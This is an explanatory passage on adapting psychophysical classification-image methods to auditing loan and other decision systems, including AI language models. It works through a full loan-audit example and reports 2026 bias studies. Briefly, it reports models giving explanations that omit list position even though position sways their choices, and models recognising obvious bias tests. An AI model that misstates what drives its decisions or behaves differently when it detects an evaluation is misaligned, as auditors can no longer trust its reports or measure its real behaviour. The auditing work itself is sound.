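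### Predicting an observer's efficiency

Ahumada's formulas show why a linear observer's map determines its efficiency relative to an ideal observer, as Murray and colleagues proved. If the observer says "yes" to a proportion $p$ of the trials with one stimulus, the expected difference between the average "yes" noise and the average "no" noise is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\varphi(Z(p))}{p(1-p)}\;w .$$

Taking the dot product of this map with the ideal template replaces $w$ with $\rho$, the correlation between the two templates. The experimenter knows $p$ and can therefore divide by the fraction, which leaves $\alpha\rho$. The square of $\alpha\rho$ is the efficiency.

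For the three-pixel observer whose internal noise equals the external noise, the expected map is $(0.90, 0.68, 0)$ and the ideal template is $(1, 0, 0)$, so their dot product is 0.90. The fraction is 1.60 when half the answers are "yes". Dividing the dot product by this fraction gives 0.57, and squaring the result gives an efficiency of 0.32, as before. A very different measured efficiency would be evidence against the linear model.

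People tend to do slightly better than their maps predict. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, asked people to find a striped patch in up to four kinds of noise. Their measured efficiencies were similar to the predicted ones, but higher overall (p < 0.001). The four observers in Conrey and Gold's *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise* (2009) also did better than their maps predicted, although their average efficiencies in white noise were only about 5.5% for striped patches and 4.1% for objects.

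The check requires an ideal observer, which researchers can calculate when they create the stimuli. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* reports an efficiency of about 0.00007 for deep networks that classify objects in white noise. A linear observer without internal noise would have this efficiency if its template had a correlation of 0.008 with the ideal template. Nobody knows the ideal decision for real loan applications, so an auditor can't use this check on them.

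### Asking the same question twice

In the *double-pass* method, the experimenter shows each noisy stimulus twice and counts how often the two answers agree. This agreement and the proportion of correct answers are enough to estimate internal noise, as Neri did in the experiment with bright and dark bars. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the method to decisions about written words, so the stimuli don't have to contain pixel noise.

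Agreement also limits how well any map can predict the answers. Suppose the observer gives its more common answer to a stimulus with probability $m$. Two answers then agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and the best possible prediction, the more common answer, is right with probability $m$. If $m$ is the same for every stimulus and the overall agreement is $x$, the best score is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2x-1}}{2}.$$

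If the observer instead always gives the same answer to some stimuli and guesses on the rest, the best score is only $x$. In all other cases, the best score lies between these two values.

Ahumada reports data from a person who looked for a striped patch in noise. The person's two answers agreed on 72% of the pairs without the patch and 76% of the pairs with it, so the best possible score is between 72% and 83% without the patch and between 76% and 86% with it.

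The same data count against a simple linear account. The agreement implied that external noise caused 39% of the variance in the person's decisions without a target and 56% with one, but for a linear observer the share should be the same in both cases. If the person had used the target itself as a template, the efficiency would have equalled this share, but it was only 19%.

Repeated answers can also show that a template is wrong even when it predicts the right accuracy. The template $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ has the same correlation with the ideal template as the three-pixel observer's real one, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, so both predict the same efficiency. On trials that contain only noise, the observer with $\gamma = 1$ agrees with itself 67% of the time and with a noiseless copy of its real template 75% of the time, but with the wrong template only 65% of the time. Ahumada recommends estimating internal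 noise from repeated answers, from accuracy and from agreement with the model, because only the correct template makes all three estimates match.

*Modeling second-order boundary perception*, a study of how people see boundaries between textures, fitted models to each of five people's answers to 3,000 stimuli, then tested the models on 1,000 others that each person saw twice. For the two better models, the median gap between a person's agreement with the model and their agreement with their own repeated answers was 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. The study treats self-agreement as the upper limit for a model, but the formula above shows that the best score can be higher, so a model that reaches this level may still have room to improve.

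In Neri's 2015 experiment, the linear maps' predictions fell about halfway between the two limits, so they may have been as good as possible. But no single linear template explained the results for all four kinds of noise. When the noise consisted of stripes at different angles, people gave negative weight to stripes at right angles to the target, while the map from pixel noise had no structure at that angle. A map can therefore predict nearly perfectly for one kind of variation and still be wrong for another. A model that divides one filter's response by the combined response of two reproduced the main features of all the maps.

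### Deterministic systems and sampled answers

If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, $x$ is 1 and the best possible score is 100%. Every wrong prediction is then the map's error, caused by either the wrong form or sampling error in its weights.

A language model that samples its answers has internal noise. Suppose its log-odds of answering "approve" rather than "decline" are $z$. Sampling at the standard temperature of 1 gives "approve" with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is equivalent to adding to $z$ noise from a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81, and approving if the total is positive. If $z$ is a weighted sum of the applicant's details, a logistic regression on the answers recovers the weights.

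How large this noise appears depends on how difficult the cases are. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* describes a simulated observer that chooses each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Estimated from its answers to repeated cases, the observer's internal noise is 1.89 times the external noise at 58% correct, but only 0.93 times at 75% correct. The three people in the experiment showed no such change, so they probably didn't choose this way. A language model that samples its answers works much like the simulated observer, so an auditor measuring its noise should repeat the same mix of easy and borderline cases that the map has to predict.

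Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable answer, doesn't guarantee consistency. Vohra and Ravikiran note in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that two of the services they tested still added randomness of their own. A service that seems consistent also needs checking, because it may be returning stored answers instead of running the model again.

### A loan audit from start to finish

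Suppose an auditor can submit applications to a lender's system and see only whether it approves or declines them. The auditor wants to know whether the decisions depend on the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood.

The auditor starts with an application close to the borderline, because one that the system always approves would reveal nothing. The auditor then independently varies the applicant's income, existing debt, credit score, amount requested and neighbourhood income, drawing each from a normal distribution with a standard deviation that reflects plausible differences between applicants.

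The system follows a deterministic rule that the auditor can't see. It adds 0.7 times income, −0.5 times debt, 0.5 times credit score and 0.1 times neighbourhood income, all measured in standard deviations from their averages, and approves if the total is above zero. But it declines every request above a fixed limit, which a tenth of applications exceed.

The auditor decides that a neighbourhood weight of 0.1 would be large enough to matter and chooses the number of queries needed to detect it. If the system approves half the applications, this weight should produce a value of 0.16 in the map, and the standard error after $N$ queries is about $2/\sqrt N$. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect after correcting for five tests, 0.16 must equal about 3.4 standard errors, which takes roughly 1,800 queries. The auditor plans 2,000 queries to make the map, 1,000 to test it and 300 exact repeats,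 and submits them all in random order.

The system approves 45% of the applications. The table shows the expected average for approved applications minus the average for declined ones.

| Detail | Weight in the hidden rule | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.7 | 1.02 |
| Existing debt | −0.5 | −0.73 |
| Credit score | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Amount requested | None below the limit | −0.35 |
| Neighbourhood income | 0.1 | 0.15 |

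When the auditor shuffles the decisions and recomputes the map many times, the largest of the five values exceeds 0.12 in 5% of the shuffled maps. If the real estimates are close to their expected values, all five details pass this test.

The 300 repeats all receive the same decision as before, so the system changes its answer less than about 1% of the time. The map correctly predicts 91% of the decisions on the 1,000 test applications. That is better than the 55% that always predicting "declined" would score, but well below the best possible score, which is close to 100% because the system is so consistent.

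The auditor looks for a pattern in the errors and finds that the system approved none of the roughly 100 largest requests. The map had shown a strict limit as a gradual effect of request size. The auditor adds the limit to the model and re-estimates the weights from all 3,000 applications. The auditor then submits 1,000 new applications, because the earlier test cases suggested the change and can't test it fairly. The new model predicts between 98% and 99% of these decisions, and small errors in the weights account for the rest.

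The auditor can report that raising neighbourhood income from one standard deviation below average to one above raises the approval rate by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 11. This estimate applies to the tested version of the system and to applications that vary over the same ranges. It doesn't show that neighbourhood income helps to predict repayment, because neighbourhood income could be a suppressor variable. It also doesn't measure the difference in approval rates between real neighbourhoods, whose residents differ in income and debt as well.

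### Audits of language models in 2026

Social scientists call a similar design a *conjoint experiment*. They randomize several attributes of a person or product and measure the *average marginal component effect*, which is how much the average response changes when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. This effect corresponds to one pixel's value in a classification image.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had 12 language models choose from sets of five invented hotels. Each model saw 3,024 sets with random ratings, prices and other attributes. Before collecting the data, the researchers used simulations to check that they could detect main effects of 2 to 3 percentage points. The table shows some of the average results.

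| Change | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |
| Listed fifth instead of first | −3.7 |

The reasons the models generated for their choices broadly matched the measured effects, but at most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned the hotel's place in the list. A model's explanation can therefore leave out something that influences its decisions, and randomizing the list order makes the influence of position measurable.

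The averages don't show how much the models differed. The certificate's effect ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points, and one model had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. The hotel names, which the researchers had chosen to be neutral, also had a small but statistically significant effect. A detail that shouldn't matter is a useful control, but a very large experiment may find that even it has some influence.

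Baig and colleagues repeated 108 sets five times for 11 of the models. Eight of these models made the same choice every time they saw a given set, even at a temperature of 0.7. For the other three, the most common choice accounted for 81% to 93% of the answers on average. These figures slightly overstate how predictable the models are, because the share of the most common choice in a few repeats is partly due to chance. In five tosses of a fair coin, for example, the more common side comes up 69% of the time on average.

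In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had eighteen models rate applications for credit, a job and a rented flat from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education, but kept finances and work history the same within each setting. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times in each setting, which produced 17,280 ratings.

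| Average difference in rating | Credit | Job | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black minus White applicants | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree minus no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Black women with degrees minus White men without | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight groups in every setting. A simple weighted sum describes this result well, without a special penalty for that combination. The three separate effects add up to 3.01, 3.64 and 3.56, almost exactly the gaps in the last row, and subtracting half of each sum from the overall average rating predicts the lowest group's average to within 0.2 points.

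Chupilkin collected many ratings but used only one financial or professional history in each setting. The ten repeats therefore make the ratings more precise but can't show whether the effects would be the same for a weaker applicant. The audit also doesn't show how many decisions would change, since a difference of 1 point affects the outcome only for applicants close to the cutoff.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. They combined 12 base profiles in each area with 40 names that suggested race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applicants with names associated with Black people received ratings 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092).

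The researchers planted artificial differences in the triage rankings to check that their method could detect a bias. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. The audit could detect large differences in these rankings but easily miss small ones.

They also found an error in one of their checks. Changing the wording of the instructions seemed to move the racial difference by −0.32 points, but the groups had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01. Randomization prevents this problem only if the groups remain balanced in every subset the auditor analyses.

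The two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. Stating that an applicant is Black is a much stronger signal of race than using a name, and the studies used different models, scales and applications. Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models obvious comparisons, in which only the names differed, and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of these as bias tests without being offered that answer. The figure was 2% for comparisons hidden among applications of varying quality.

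### Which controls carry over

The table shows how the main controls from psychophysics apply to a system that makes decisions about applications.

| Control | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the responses | Unchanged | It needs only the list of inputs and decisions. |
| Predicting held-out decisions | Unchanged | Any map that makes predictions can be wrong about new cases. |
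| Correcting for multiple tests | Unchanged | Testing many attributes produces chance findings, just as testing many pixels does. |
| Adding random noise | With changes | The auditor has to vary plausible details, because pixel-style noise makes text meaningless. |
| Keeping people about 75% correct | With changes | There may be no known right answer, so the auditor keeps cases near the borderline instead. |
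| Showing each stimulus twice | With changes | Repeats need separate sessions and no stored answers. They measure randomness in the model and the service. |
| Comparing maps with and without a target | With changes | There is no target, but the auditor can compare maps made around different base applications. |
| Comparing efficiency with an ideal observer | No, for real cases | Nobody knows the ideal decision for a real applicant. |
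| Smoothing and cluster tests | No, for separate attributes | Income and debt have no natural neighbours, unlike pixels. |
| Modelling reaction times | No, for most online services | Delays depend on network traffic and the length of the answer as well as the decision. |

### Text and implausible applications

An experimenter can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. The auditor has to choose particular substitutions, and the results apply only to those. Replacing one name with another may change the applicant's apparent social class as well as race.

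Attributes with only two values also raise the same problem as +1 and −1 noise. An attribute that the system uses can have an average effect of zero because another attribute always outweighs it. Varying some other detail continuously would bring more cases close to the borderline and reveal the first attribute's influence.

Varying each detail independently can produce unlikely combinations, such as a very low income with an excellent credit score. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to fill in a missing detail. One draws it independently of the known details, and the other draws it from cases that share those details. The two methods give the same results only if the details are unrelated in the real data. The second method avoids unlikely applicants, but it can attribute to income an effect that comes from the credit score.

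An auditor can keep the independent design, exclude impossible cases and check how much the remaining unlikely cases affect the results. Baig and colleagues removed choices in which one hotel was at least as good as another in every respect. The effects of rating and price changed by about 2.4 percentage points, which is small compared with effects of 30 points.

### Explaining one person's decision

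An average effect can be accurate without explaining why the system declined a particular applicant. In the loan example, raising neighbourhood income by two standard deviations increases the approval rate by 7 percentage points. The system is deterministic and this change can only help, so about 7 in 100 applicants go from declined to approved and the other 93 get the same decision as before.

To explain one decision, the auditor has to vary that person's own application. This can fail if the changes are too small. If the applicant's request is well above the lending limit, every small variation would be declined and the map would be blank. Changing one detail at a time can also fail. If the request is above the limit and the weighted total is slightly below zero, neither a smaller request nor a higher income would be enough for approval on its own, but the two together would. The auditor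 would therefore have to search for combinations of changes that reverse the decision.

When a language model samples its answers, the decision may also depend on chance. If the model approves the same application 60% of the time, the auditor can explain what raises or lowers that probability, but nothing in the application explains why this particular answer was "declined".
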